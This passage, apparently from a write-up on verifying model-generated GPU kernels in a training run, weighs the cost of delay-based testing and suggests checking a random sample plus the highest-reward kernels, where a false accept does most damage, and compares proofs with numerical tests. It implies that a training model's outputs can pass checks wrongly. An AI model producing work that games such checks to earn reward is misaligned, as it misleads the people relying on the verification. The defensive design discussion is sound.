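Testing with delays is too slow to use on every kernel in a training run. At 88 seconds each, the 512 kernels in one of Kevin's training steps would take 12.5 GPU-hours. A training system could instead test a random sample plus the kernels with the highest rewards, where a false accept does the most damage.

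A proof over all shapes makes the most sense for a library kernel, whose developers can't predict how people will call it. A proof at one shape is enough for a kernel that a dispatcher calls only at that shape. If the contract allows any correct method, including approximations such as the polynomial sigmoid, a good kernel may fail an equivalence check, so acceptance should depend on numerical tests instead.
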